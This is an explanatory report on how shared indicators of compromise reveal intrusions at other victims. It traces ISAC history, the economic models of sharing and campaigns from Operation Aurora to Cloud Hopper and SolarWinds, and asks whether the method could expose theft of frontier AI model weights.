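# How threat-information sharing exposes breaches at other victims, and whether it could do so for frontier AI developers

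## How evidence from one victim can expose a breach at another

Cross-victim correlation means using evidence from one victim of a computer intrusion to discover that the same intruder has broken into others. In an invented but typical case, company A, a manufacturer, finds malware on an office computer and notices that the malware connects every few hours to a server A has no business with. A passes the server's internet address to other companies in its industry. An analyst at company B searches the firewall's records for the address and finds that a machine in the accounts department began connecting to it six months earlier and continued for three weeks. B had raised no alarm at the time because nobody there had reason to suspect the address.

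The server in this story is a control server, a computer that an intruder uses to send commands to hacked machines or to receive stolen data. Its address is an indicator of compromise (indicator for short), a specific trace of an intruder that other organisations can search for. A domain name or a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can also be an indicator. B's analyst carried out a retrospective search, which means searching stored logs for something whose significance became known only later. If B's security supplier had done the search, it would have used telemetry, the records of activity that security products and cloud services collect from many customers' systems. Intruders also have characteristic methods, such as a preferred way of stealing passwords. Security specialists call these methods tactics, techniques and procedures, or tradecraft. Tradecraft is harder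 for an intruder to change than an address, but it is also harder for a defender to search for.

### The steps, and how each one fails

A's discovery helps B only if somebody detects the intruder, extracts something searchable, shares it, searches old logs for it, confirms that a match is a real breach, and notifies the others concerned.

Detection can take months when the intruder is careful. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the breaches that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, heard from an outsider in 34 percent, and heard from the attacker in 14 percent. Spies went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases. These figures don't quite measure cross-victim correlation, because an outsider may learn of a breach in some other way, such as by seeing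 stolen data for sale, and a company that finds a published address in its own logs may be counted as having discovered the breach itself. The figures also exclude intrusions that are still undiscovered.

An investigator who has found malware still needs something that others can look for, such as the address of its control server. Sometimes that address is readable in the program. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) describes harder cases, in which the malware keeps the address only in memory or generates new addresses on demand. An analyst then has to capture the machine's memory or reverse-engineer the program to recover them. Encryption also makes the malware's traffic look much like ordinary web browsing.

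The evidence an investigator extracts also varies in how long it stays useful. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how hard they are for an intruder to replace. Hashes rank lowest, because changing a single bit of a file produces a different hash. An able intruder can change internet addresses with almost no effort. A new domain name must be registered, and may take a day or two to become visible across the internet. Replacing a tool takes research, development and practice, and changing tradecraft means learning to work differently. Paine and colleagues add that indicators that are harder to replace are less precise: a hash identifies one file almost without error, whereas tradecraft can resemble the normal work of a system administrator. Records of tradecraft are also scarce. In January 2023, by their count, the open exchange AlienVault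 held about 65 million domain names and 5.5 million file hashes, but only 631 entries for groups, meaning combinations of tradecraft.

Bianco's ranking was meant for future defence, and it changes somewhat for a search of past records. An intruder who abandons a server today cannot remove its address from the records B made last spring without breaking into the logs. For a retrospective search, whether the intruder ever used the same address at both companies matters more than whether the intruder still uses it.

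*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observes that passing evidence on is usually voluntary and that many organisations receive indicators without publishing any. It also lists reasons for holding back. Lawyers may limit what a company can release, security logs can reveal how it defends itself, and a careless disclosure can disrupt an investigation. Some companies will share only anonymously. This lowers the risk to their reputation, but recipients then have less confidence in the information and cannot tell whether two reports come from one victim or two.

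A source can also limit how widely recipients share its information, usually with the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a set of labels from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The source labels the information, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely than the label allows must first get the source's explicit permission.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
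|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The label affects who can search for an address. "Clients" here means those who receive security services from the recipient, so a security company may use an address marked TLP:AMBER to protect its customers, but not one marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Someone who hears an address in a TLP:RED meeting needs the source's permission to give it even to the colleague who runs the log searches.

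A recipient can search for the address only in logs it has kept, and company B was lucky to have kept its logs long enough. Mandiant treats 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs; under that policy, B would have deleted the record of its six-month-old connections. The problem is acute with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies with suspected links to China have installed at American law firms, technology companies and other organizations. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that it went undetected for an average of 393 days. In many of those cases, the victim no longer had logs from the time of entry. The last 90 days of logs may reveal an intruder who is still active, but earlier logs are needed to establish how the intruder got in or to find an intrusion that ended before then.

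Some records never exist, because BRICKSTORM runs on network appliances and similar equipment that cannot run the usual security software and that companies often leave out of central logging. Intruders also wipe logs and falsify the dates on files. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) advises companies to keep logs well beyond 90 days and to send copies to central storage, where an intruder on the original machine cannot easily reach them. Backups sometimes preserve the missing evidence. In several cases, Mandiant's investigators found BRICKSTORM in old backup images after it had gone from the live systems.

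A match in the logs is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a breach. As Paine and colleagues point out, a control server may be a hacked machine that still does legitimate work for its owner, so a connection to it may be innocent. Addresses are also reassigned. B's analyst would want to know when A saw the server in use and what the malware did with it, then examine the accounts machine for the malware. Finding no match is even less conclusive, because the intruder may have used another server or B may have lost the relevant logs.

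If B confirms the breach, its investigators may find a second control server, whose address A can then search for. The exchange ends if B cleans its machines and tells nobody. Victims also need to know whom to tell. Johnson and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that realises that all the employees who received a fraudulent email had attended the same conference six months before. It contacts the organisers and other attendees' employers, who then check their own mail and network logs. The company could work out who else was at risk because it understood how the criminals had picked their targets, which an internet address alone would not have revealed.

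### Five kinds of link between victims

A shared control server, as with A and B, is the easiest link to search for. Anyone with logs can run the search, and a confirmed match is strong evidence of a single intruder. But an intruder can easily avoid creating this link, at some expense, by setting up a separate server for each victim. Yoder and colleagues found no control domain or malware sample that BRICKSTORM's operators had used at more than one victim.

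Victims may instead share a supplier. An intruder inside a managed service provider, a company that runs computer systems for other companies, can move into its customers' networks, as happened in the Cloud Hopper campaign. In the SolarWinds case, which came to light in 2020, attackers got in through a tampered software update. Kutscher describes a 2025 variant in which attackers stole access keys from companies that sell online software and used them to take data from those companies' customers. Investigators who find such a supplier can start from its customer list even if they have no indicator, though the list may be long and most of the customers on it untouched.

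Shared tools or methods can connect victims even when the servers differ. For BRICKSTORM, Yoder and colleagues published file-matching patterns that recognise the program even though its operators alter it for each victim, and several companies found it by running such patterns over their backups. Yoder and colleagues also listed suspicious behaviour to look for. For example, an appliance should rarely contact the internet except to reach its manufacturer, so other outbound connections are suspicious. Another sign is a copy of the virtual machine that holds an organisation's passwords, made at night and deleted soon afterwards. Searching for such behaviour requires skilled staff who know what is normal on their network. Shared tools or methods are also weaker evidence that the same intruder was responsible, because many intruders use the same freely available malware.

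Victims that use the same cloud service are linked through its operator, which may hold logs of activity in every customer's account. If it does, its staff can search all accounts at once for a suspicious address or stolen key found in one case, without asking each customer for records. Customers rely on the operator to keep the right logs, run the search and tell them the result.

Finally, an observer such as a security company may see the otherwise unconnected systems of many customers. Its software may run at thousands of organisations, and its investigators may work for several victims of the same intruder who do not know of one another. Mandiant could report that BRICKSTORM's operators reused no domains only because it had samples from several victims to compare. Such an observer knows little about organisations that are not its customers, or about devices that do not run its software.

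### Who joins the evidence

Companies in the same industry often share threat information through a membership body called an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). They tend to face the same intruders, so one member's evidence is more likely to match activity in another's logs. An ISAC still depends on what members choose to submit and on whether they are willing to search their own records for what others report.

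Governments have sources that companies lack, including intelligence services and reports from victims in many industries. They can warn particular victims in private or publish a joint advisory, a warning from several agencies that usually contains indicators, a description of the attackers' methods and advice on searching for them. Even a short list of indicators gives defenders something to search for. Paine and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and private companies compiled five internet addresses, seven domain names and nine file hashes and email subject lines for APT33, a group that industry analysts judge to be state-sponsored. In November 2021 a joint American, British and Australian advisory added eight hashes and three addresses. Secrecy often makes government information harder to use. Johnson and colleagues note that companies struggle to use classified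 warnings because clearances are slow and costly to obtain and many foreign employees cannot get them.

Security companies and cloud providers already hold telemetry from many customers, so they can often use evidence from one victim to find a breach at another without a report from either. They may then notify the affected customers directly or publish indicators for everyone else.

### Why stolen model weights are a hard case

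Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could find it unusually hard to notice the theft of a model. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent or supervision. Copying the files doesn't disrupt the developer's service, and the thief can run the copy on private machines whose logs the developer cannot read. Criminals who want a ransom must reveal the theft to collect it, but a government that wants the model for its own use has good reason to keep the theft secret. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, at least requires querying the stronger model, usually through its developer's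 own service. When weights are stolen, the developer's only evidence is of the break-in and the copying, so staff who miss both may have nothing to notice later.

Evidence from another developer could then be the best chance of discovering a theft of model weights. Six companies have an agreement that covers cyber-threat indicators, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Comparing evidence from different victims has exposed breaches in industries with hundreds or thousands of possible victims. It is unclear whether it could also expose a theft from one of a handful of rival AI developers. A developer that found an intruder would need to be willing to tell its competitors, and the intruder must also have left traces there that another company could recognise.

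## 1998–2013: The first sharing bodies and the first campaigns traced from victim to victim

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), a policy for protecting critical infrastructure such as banks, power grids and telephone networks. Private companies owned most of these systems, so they held most of the evidence of attacks on them. A government summary, *Clinton Administration's Policy on Critical Infrastructure*, describes a single information sharing and analysis center that would collect and analyze information from companies, then pass it to industry and to a threat assessment center run by the FBI. Industries instead set up their own centers, starting with the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in October 1999. According to a 2004 table by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, telecommunications followed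 in January 2000, information technology in December 2000 and chemicals in April 2002.

The founders mainly wanted early warning. In *Statement of Roger W. Ferguson, Jr* (1999), Ferguson gave the Federal Reserve's support to a center for timely analysis and reliable exchange of information on attacks, threats and weaknesses. American Banker's *Firm Hired by Banks, Brokers Wards Off Hackers* describes an alert from 2000 about a new denial-of-service attack, which puts a system out of action by overloading it. FS-ISAC sent the alert by fax, pager and email to more than 300 security chiefs and network administrators. Such a warning helps a bank prepare for an attack but doesn't reveal an intruder who is already inside.

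### What happens to a member's report

FS-ISAC now passes on indicators as well as warnings. Under its *Operating Rules*, a bank that finds malware contacting an unfamiliar server may report the server's address but doesn't have to. If the bank reports it, software verifies the sender, extracts indicators such as the address, and compares them with commercial databases and earlier reports. Analysts assess the report and send an alert to other members, some of whom also receive the indicators as a feed that their security software can read. The alert leaves out the bank's name unless the bank agrees to include it. FS-ISAC applies TLP:AMBER unless the bank has chosen a confidentiality label, and gives nothing to government agencies without the bank's explicit permission.

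When FS-ISAC's staff compare a new report with earlier ones, they may notice that two banks have reported the same server when neither knows about the other. The staff can then bring the two victims together. FS-ISAC's *Incident Response* describes private TLP:RED chat channels that admit only the members directly affected by an incident.

A victim can also hide its identity from the sharing body. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and financial regulators. Its anonymous submission form confirms that an authorised subscriber sent the report, but nobody learns which one. Subscribers must remove identifying details themselves, and staff check for any they missed. This may persuade a central bank to report a breach that it would otherwise keep secret. But another subscriber that finds the same intruder cannot contact the first victim directly, so it can only post its findings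 to the whole forum and hope the first victim reads them.

Members shared little in the early years, and the Traffic Light Protocol and anonymous submission helped to change this, according to the summary of a talk by Bill Nelson in IQPC's *Agenda Day 2*, a 2019 conference programme. Nelson, a former chief executive of FS-ISAC, was not a neutral judge. Companies also had legal worries, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004). They feared that the government might have to release their reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request official records, and that cooperating with competitors might break antitrust law. Congress addressed some of these worries in a 2015 law.

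### Why companies might not share

Legal protection might not have been enough to get companies to share information. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which companies refuse to share even when sharing carries no legal risk and no direct cost.

The model has two companies. Each decides how much to spend on security, and each can share some fraction of the resulting knowledge. Company 1's probability of a breach, P₁, falls as its own spending, x₁, rises. It also falls as company 1 receives more from company 2, an amount equal to company 2's spending, x₂, multiplied by the fraction it shares, θ₂. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Company 1 chooses x₁ to minimise its expected total cost:

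P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here L₁ is the loss that a breach would cause. Company 2 faces the same problem with the subscripts swapped. Gordon and colleagues assume that neither company's profits depend on whether the other suffers a breach. They note that a company that gained customers from a rival's breach would have another reason to keep quiet.

If a sharing body could set and enforce the fraction of its knowledge that each company shares, both companies would benefit. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each would spend $100 alone and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends about $67 and receives the equivalent of $33 from the other, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost. Under other assumptions, sharing can make a company more or less secure, but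 its expected total cost always falls. The companies still free-ride because neither counts the benefit of its spending to the other, so a little more spending by either would leave the pair better off.

When the companies choose for themselves how much to share, they share nothing. The information company 1 shares helps only company 2, which then spends less on security and so has less to share in return. Sharing therefore raises company 1's expected costs, and company 2 faces the same incentive. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing body could charge each company for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under the best arrangement. Each company would then treat the other's losses as its own. However, the body would have to measure those losses, which it could not do for a theft that nobody had noticed.

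There was little evidence of how companies actually behaved. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC. This fits the model, but many of the companies may have had no ISAC to notify.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two companies sell competing products. Each first decides how much to invest in security and how much to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sets its price. Sharing is risky because news of a company's breaches may leak and drive customers away. As a real example of such mistrust, Gal-Or and Ghose cite Next Generation Software Services, which cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, in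 January 2003 after accusing it of passing the company's reports of software flaws to third parties. But customers in the model also have more confidence in a company that can learn from its competitor, so each company's sharing increases demand for the other's product.

A company can profit from helping its rival in this way because the rival raises its price when demand rises, which lets the first company charge more too. Stronger competition increases sharing because a price war is especially damaging when products are close substitutes, and the companies share more to avoid one. Larger companies also share more because they have more sales to gain from. If one company shares more, the other does too, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model it would free-ride.

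These results require that one company's sharing increase demand for the other's product. Otherwise, neither shares anything. The harm that a company suffers when its rival invests in security must also be fairly small. Sharing is less attractive if a company spends more on security as its sales grow, because shared knowledge then makes each sale cheaper for its rival, which can cut its prices. Joining a sharing body may also be a mistake for a company whose customers already consider its rival more secure. Even when conditions favour sharing, the companies share less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore recommend that governments encourage companies to coordinate on security while forbidding them to coordinate on prices.

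Neither model quite fits cross-victim correlation, because both concentrate on knowledge that helps prevent future breaches. A victim that reports a control server may also benefit directly by learning more about its own breach from the replies, and neither model includes that benefit.

### Three campaigns with many victims

The three cases below are the first widely known discoveries of this kind. In each, a victim or a security company, rather than an ISAC, found the other victims and made the campaign public.

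In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its corporate systems, in which intruders stole intellectual property. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), published on 12 January, reported that its investigation had found at least twenty other large companies targeted in a similar way. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. Mark (2010), in *Google May Pull Plug on China*, reported that Google was informing the other victims itself. In March, Google (2010) gave the number as more than twenty other US companies.

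Google's announcement did not explain how its investigators had identified the other targets. The information technology industry had had an ISAC for nine years, but the targets also included finance, media and chemical companies. No single industry's ISAC would have covered them all, so an ISAC might have missed the connection. Google also had reasons for going public that the economic models leave out. It had found that outsiders were reading the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and it disclosed the attack while announcing that it would stop censoring its search results in China.

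The link between victims is much clearer in Operation Shady RAT, a campaign that the security company McAfee made public in August 2011. (A RAT is a remote access tool, a program that lets an intruder operate someone else's computer.) According to Alperovitch's *Revealed*, the intruders sent an employee a malicious email. If the employee opened it on a computer that lacked security updates, malware installed itself and contacted a control server, which returned a web page with commands hidden in its code. Infected machines at dozens of organisations used the same server, so McAfee could identify many victims when it gained access to the server and read its logs, which went back to mid-2006.

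According to C4ISR Journal's *McAfee reveals ‘Shady RAT’ espionage ring* (2011), the logs contained the internet addresses of the victims' firewalls and email gateways, and McAfee had to work out who owned each address. It first counted 72 victims, then 71 after working with the South Korean government and concluding that a Korean agency had probably not been a victim. Many more victims appeared in the logs, but with too little information to identify them. The 71 included 13 defence contractors, the United Nations and several Olympic committees, and 49 of them were in the United States. Some intrusions lasted less than a month, and the longest continued on and off for 28 months.

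Most of the victims had already removed this malware, but Alperovitch could not tell how many had understood what had happened and how many had merely cleaned an infected machine. McAfee helped about half a dozen victims investigate. Spokesmen for the International Olympic Committee and the World Anti-Doping Agency, both of which McAfee named as victims, said they were unaware of the intrusions. Their security staff may have known more, but some victims may have first heard the news from reporters.

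Accounts differ on when McAfee found the server. C4ISR Journal gives 2009, while eWeek's *Huge Shady RAT Cyber-Attack Likely Targeted 'Thousands' More Victims* (2011) reports that McAfee had known of the attacks since 2009 but learned how far they reached only when it found the server in March 2011.

The logs were less useful for finding current victims. They show 38 victims in 2009, 17 in 2010 and 9 in 2011. Alperovitch thinks the number fell because defenders had learned to block the known indicators, so the intruder increasingly used new malware and servers. If so, later victims would not appear in the logs. McAfee's success may also have been partly due to the intruder's carelessness, since a more careful intruder could have kept less revealing logs. In iTnews' *McAfee says nothing shady about Shady RAT*, Hon Lau, a researcher at the rival security company Symantec, disputed that the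 campaign was especially advanced and pointed to errors in how the intruder had set up its servers.

Mandiant found the victims in its best-known case mainly through its own work for clients. Its report *APT1* (2013) attributed a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Virus Bulletin's *Hundreds of APTs linked to Chinese Army department* (2013) reports Mandiant's finding that the group stole data from at least 141 organisations, 115 of them in the United States, and kept access to each for about a year on average. The victims came from 20 industries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* A passage quoted in Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"* says that Mandiant based its conclusions about Chinese espionage groups on hundreds of investigations.

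Mandiant's investigators could tell clients about a breach, and for everyone else the company published more than 3,000 indicators with the report. These included domain names, internet addresses, encryption certificates and file hashes, according to SecurityWeek's *Unit in China's PLA Behind Massive Cyber Espionage Operation*. Any organisation could search its own records for signs of APT1 without joining a sharing body or telling anyone that it suspected a breach. McAfee's report, by contrast, had named some victims and described the others only by industry and country.

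Publishing the indicators also showed APT1 which of its servers and programs Mandiant had identified. Such exposure can prompt a group to change what it uses. APT10, another Chinese group, changed its tools after a security company described them in a 2013 report.

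## 2014–2018: Cloud Hopper and the hacked service providers

After the 2013 report, APT10 began breaking into managed service providers, which need access to their clients' networks to do their work, so it could reach many companies through a few break-ins. Security teams at the accounting and consulting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems exposed the campaign in April 2017 and named it Operation Cloud Hopper. Their report, *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), says that APT10 had almost certainly been attacking several providers since 2016 and had probably started as early as 2014. It may have started even earlier, since Barry and Volz (2019) report in *Ghosts in the Clouds*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that intruders reached the mining company Rio Tinto through the Canadian provider CGI as far back as 2013.

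### From a provider into its clients

The intruders often began by emailing a provider's employees, hoping that someone would reveal a password or install malware. At other times they came in through a contractor's systems. Once inside, they stole administrators' passwords and looked for jump servers, the machines that connect a provider's network to its clients' systems. An intruder with the right password could then log in to a client's computers just as the provider's staff did. *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment of two alleged members of APT10, describes how the group used stolen passwords to take over computers on which it had installed no malware.

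PwC and BAE Systems report that the intruders compressed the files they wanted to steal into archives, which they often hid in a computer's Recycle Bin. They copied the archives to the provider's network or to another victim's, and from there to their own servers. According to Barry and Volz, one company later found data from at least five others on its systems. The intruders usually deleted the archives afterwards, so victims could not tell which files they had lost.

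The simplest retrospective search, in which a client checks its firewall records for APT10's control servers, could miss data stolen by this route, because the data had gone to the client's own service provider over a trusted connection. The connection to the control server would appear only in the records of the provider, or of an unrelated company whose network the intruders had used as a relay.

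### How the victims came to light

Much of the public record comes from a Reuters investigation, *Inside the West’s failed fight against China’s ‘Cloud Hopper’ hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019). It drew on interviews with 30 people involved and on hundreds of pages of company documents, court filings and intelligence briefings.

Hewlett Packard (HP) first found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012. The company called in outside experts, who found infections dating back to at least January 2010. HP's staff tracked the intruders and then removed all their known footholds at once, but the intruders returned, and this cycle continued for at least five years. Barry and Volz attribute this partly to the intruders having gained access to the company's incident response team, which let them watch it work.

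In 2015 the FBI told Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which took over HP's services business, that infected computers were communicating with an external server. HPE already knew that it had intruders, but the FBI's tip led it to combine three separate investigations into one, called Tripleplay. A presentation to executives in late 2016 reported that the hackers had compromised up to 122 systems that HPE managed and 102 more that it was about to transfer to a new company, DXC Technology.

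Also in 2015, investigators found that at least four HP machines dedicated to one client, the travel reservation company Sabre, were sending large amounts of data to an external server. Bloomberg's *American Airlines, Sabre Said to Be Hit in Hacks Backed by China* (2015) describes a search at American Airlines, which had once owned Sabre and still shared some network infrastructure with it. American had received internet addresses used by the hackers who stole personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. One person familiar with the inquiry said the addresses matched activity in the airline's logs. American denied that this was a breach. Its spokesman told Reuters (2015) that outside experts had checked addresses, digital signatures and the style of attack, and found no evidence of a similar intrusion.

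The public evidence doesn't show whether the match was innocent or the experts missed something. It is also unclear who the intruders were. Bloomberg's sources blamed the group behind the personnel office theft and did not mention APT10 or HP, but Stubbs and colleagues later counted Sabre among Cloud Hopper's victims. Western officials told them that several groups backed by the Chinese government had taken part, and that APT10 was the most feared of these.

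In early 2016 a PwC team under Kris McConkey, a senior investigator, detected a large attack during a routine security audit of an international consulting firm. The intruders had come in through the consulting firm's cloud provider. This was so unusual that the team at first thought it was an isolated case, but then it saw the same pattern at other clients. PwC could connect the cases because it worked for several of the victims. The link between them was shared tradecraft (the method of entry), not a shared server. McConkey's team began to exchange information with other security companies that had noticed similar intrusions.

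Hackers broke into the Swedish telecoms manufacturer Ericsson five times between 2014 and 2017. In a response code-named Pinot Noir, which began in September 2016, Ericsson's security staff traced the intrusion to a connection with the service provider HPE. They could not always tell what the intruders wanted, partly because someone had altered logs and deleted files.

From late 2016 PwC and BAE Systems pooled their evidence. Both belonged to a British government scheme for companies that respond to serious intrusions, and through it they worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to notify providers, known victims and authorities in other countries. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's chief executive, said in *Advice on managing enterprise security published after major cyber campaign detected* (2017) that the centre could not have uncovered the scale of the attacks so quickly without these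 partners. Martin was promoting a centre that had opened two months earlier, but his account fits the experience of PwC, which had seen one case as an oddity until it had others to compare it with.

Barry and Volz report that in early 2017, security companies, infected providers and dozens of victims jointly tried to expel the intruders. Investigators put fake entries in executives' calendars to suggest that the executives would be away at a weekend event. Then, outside the intruders' usual working hours, the investigators shut down the stolen accounts and isolated the infected servers. APT10 soon came back and attacked new targets, including IBM.

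PwC and BAE Systems published their report that April, with a technical annex of indicators. An American government alert, CISA's *Intrusions Affecting Multiple Victims Across Multiple Sectors*, then combined those indicators with others from several security companies, Japan's national incident response team and the NCSC.

### How domains and customer lists pointed to more victims

APT10's malware mostly contacted its control servers through dynamic DNS, a service that lets the owner of a domain name quickly point it to a different internet address. The group could therefore move to a new server without changing the malware on a victim's computer, and get around filters that blocked its old addresses. Prosecutors count about 1,300 malicious domains in the campaign against providers.

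But the group reused IP addresses across its domains, so investigators could link one domain to another. Suppose the malware at one company contacts domain X and the malware at another contacts domain Y. The two victims share no indicator, but if records show that X and Y pointed to the same address at the same time, the same intruder probably controlled both. A company that finds X in its logs should then also search for Y and any other domain that has shared an address with either.

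BAE Systems' *APT10 Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) describes a network of such links that had grown too large to draw usefully. BAE's analysts traced one recent control domain to servers that the security company FireEye had described in 2014. PwC and BAE Systems also found links to a separate campaign against Japanese organisations, in which the intruders registered domains that imitated those of ministries and universities. The registrants gave different names and street addresses, but six of the domains used the same name server, and some shared internet addresses with the Cloud Hopper domains.

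These links are weak evidence unless the dates match and other evidence supports them, because one address may host many unrelated websites. CISA warned that the changing addresses made the campaign harder to track. They also made old logs harder to search, because a company that had recorded only the addresses its computers contacted, and not the domain names, would need to know where each of APT10's domains had pointed on a given day.

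Investigators could also work from the providers' customer lists. All the victims that BAE Systems identified were either providers or their customers, and HPE's documents show that many of its compromised machines served several clients. By mid-2017 HPE had an internal chart of code-named client investigations, including Oculus for Ericsson, Silver Scale for the Brazilian mining company Vale and Greenxmass for the Swedish manufacturer SKF.

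Barry and Volz identified hundreds of companies linked to breached providers. One was the insurer Allianz, which said it had found no evidence of APT10 in its systems. Indicators could help investigators decide which clients to check first. In early 2017 HPE's analysts saw that computers at a subsidiary of Huntington Ingalls, which builds submarines for the US Navy, were connecting to a server that APT10 controlled. Huntington Ingalls later said it was confident that nobody had breached its data through HPE or DXC.

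### Warnings that did not reach the clients

A provider could best carry out this search because it had the customer list and the records of its jump servers. It also had the most to lose from telling clients what it found. According to Stubbs and colleagues, providers withheld information because they feared legal liability and bad publicity.

Two former HPE employees said that in the Sabre case, managers gave the company's own investigators access only grudgingly and warned them against telling Sabre everything. One said they had the skills to help but "were just not allowed to do that." In a 2016 memo about another investigation, White Wolf, HPE's lawyers forbade staff to share any information about the investigation, its effect on HPE or the company's response with anyone outside the project. Security staff at other affected providers also often could not discuss the intrusions with colleagues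 who were not assigned to the case. Such secrecy can keep intruders from learning of an investigation, which was a real danger at a company whose response team they were watching. But it can also prevent an analyst working on one client's case from recognising the same server in another's.

Governments had the same difficulty warning clients. Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said the department had asked providers to notify their customers, but that they did not always do so and the government could not force them to. The department could have named the providers publicly, but Reuters (2018) reported that no government or security company had done so in its warnings since 2017. A client that read the April 2017 reports would have learned that APT10 was attacking service providers, but not whether its own provider was among them. CISA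 advised clients to ask their providers, and the NCSC recommended "extreme caution" with any provider unwilling to share information.

Asking the providers might not have been enough. Barry and Volz report that HPE told some clients they were safe without noticing that the intruders had already re-entered their networks. Investigators told Barry and Volz that many of the big providers had stonewalled clients, and that some cooperated only after pressure from Western governments. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security were frustrated enough to start revising federal contracts to require providers to comply with future investigations. Legal protection for companies that share indicators would not have solved this problem, because it doesn't require them to share anything.

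HPE disputed much of this. Its spokesman, Adam Bauer, said the company had worked diligently to protect its customers, and strongly denied that it had failed to cooperate fully with government authorities. That denial does not address what HPE told its clients, but American Airlines said HPE had notified it of an incident in 2015. DXC said that neither it nor any client whose systems it controlled had suffered a material impact since DXC was created in 2017. IBM said it had no evidence that the intruders had compromised sensitive corporate data. Fujitsu, NTT Data, Dimension Data and Tata Consultancy Services, which Reuters also named as victims, declined to comment.

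The clients' replies were similarly guarded. Sabre said its investigation had found no loss of traveller data, but would not say whether the intruders took anything else. SKF acknowledged the breach and said it had found no access to commercially sensitive information. Ericsson would not discuss specific incidents, although its chief security officer said companies would benefit from more openness about them. Because the intruders deleted their archives and altered logs, a company that found no evidence of theft could not be sure that nothing had been stolen.

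### How APT10 responded to exposure

Published indicators reached the clients that providers had not warned, but APT10 could read the indicators too. In August 2013 FireEye published a detailed analysis of Poison Ivy, a remote access tool that APT10 and several other Chinese groups used. APT10 then switched from Poison Ivy to PlugX. PwC and BAE Systems judge it highly likely, meaning a probability of 76 to 90 percent, that the report caused the change. In late 2016 they watched the group change tools again, testing versions of Quasar, a freely available remote access tool, and introducing two programs of its own, ChChes and RedLeaves. By then so many public reports had linked PlugX to Chinese groups that using it made an intruder easy to identify.

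Timing alone cannot prove the cause, and PwC and BAE Systems acknowledge that intruders often re-evaluate their tools anyway. But prosecutors describe the same reaction on two other occasions. In February 2007 InfraGard, a partnership between American businesses and the FBI, published a list of APT10's domains, and the group soon stopped using them. After a security company published more of its domains in April 2017, the group switched to new domains and malware variants.

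Publishing therefore mainly hampered the search for later intrusions, since old logs could still contain the abandoned domains. APT10 had also changed its malware without fully separating its new servers from its old ones, so PwC and BAE Systems could connect them. Before publishing, the two firms had worked with the NCSC to notify known victims, which gave those companies a chance to investigate while APT10 did not yet know which of its domains had been found.

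### The indictment and the missing count

On 20 December 2018 the US Department of Justice unsealed its indictment of Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Prosecutors alleged that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. Britain and other American allies also blamed the ministry. China denied involvement. Both men were probably still in China a year later, and no court has tested the allegations against them.

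The indictment lists 14 corporate victims of the campaign against providers, including a bank, a mining company and a biotechnology company, but does not name them. Reuters identified HPE and IBM as breached providers the next day, and Stubbs and colleagues added six more in June 2019. By that December, Barry and Volz had counted at least a dozen. Some of the providers' clients may have learned of the breaches from the press.

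Nobody has established how many clients the intruders reached or how much they took. Luke Dembosky, a former Justice Department official who advises companies that APT10 has attacked, told Barry and Volz that probably dozens of victims still did not know they had been breached. Barry and Volz also examined data from the security company SecurityScorecard that showed thousands of internet addresses still contacting APT10's network between April and mid-November 2019, more than two years after PwC and BAE Systems published their indicators.

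## 2020: SolarWinds, from missed connections to one public disclosure

In 2020 Russian hackers reached their victims through an update to Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and configure their networks. The hackers hid a backdoor in the update, and Orion's maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, unknowingly distributed it to about 18,000 customers. Between May and September, investigators at three victims noticed something wrong with an Orion server, but none of them found the backdoor. The security company FireEye found it in December, after the hackers had broken into FireEye itself.

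### How the backdoor reached its victims

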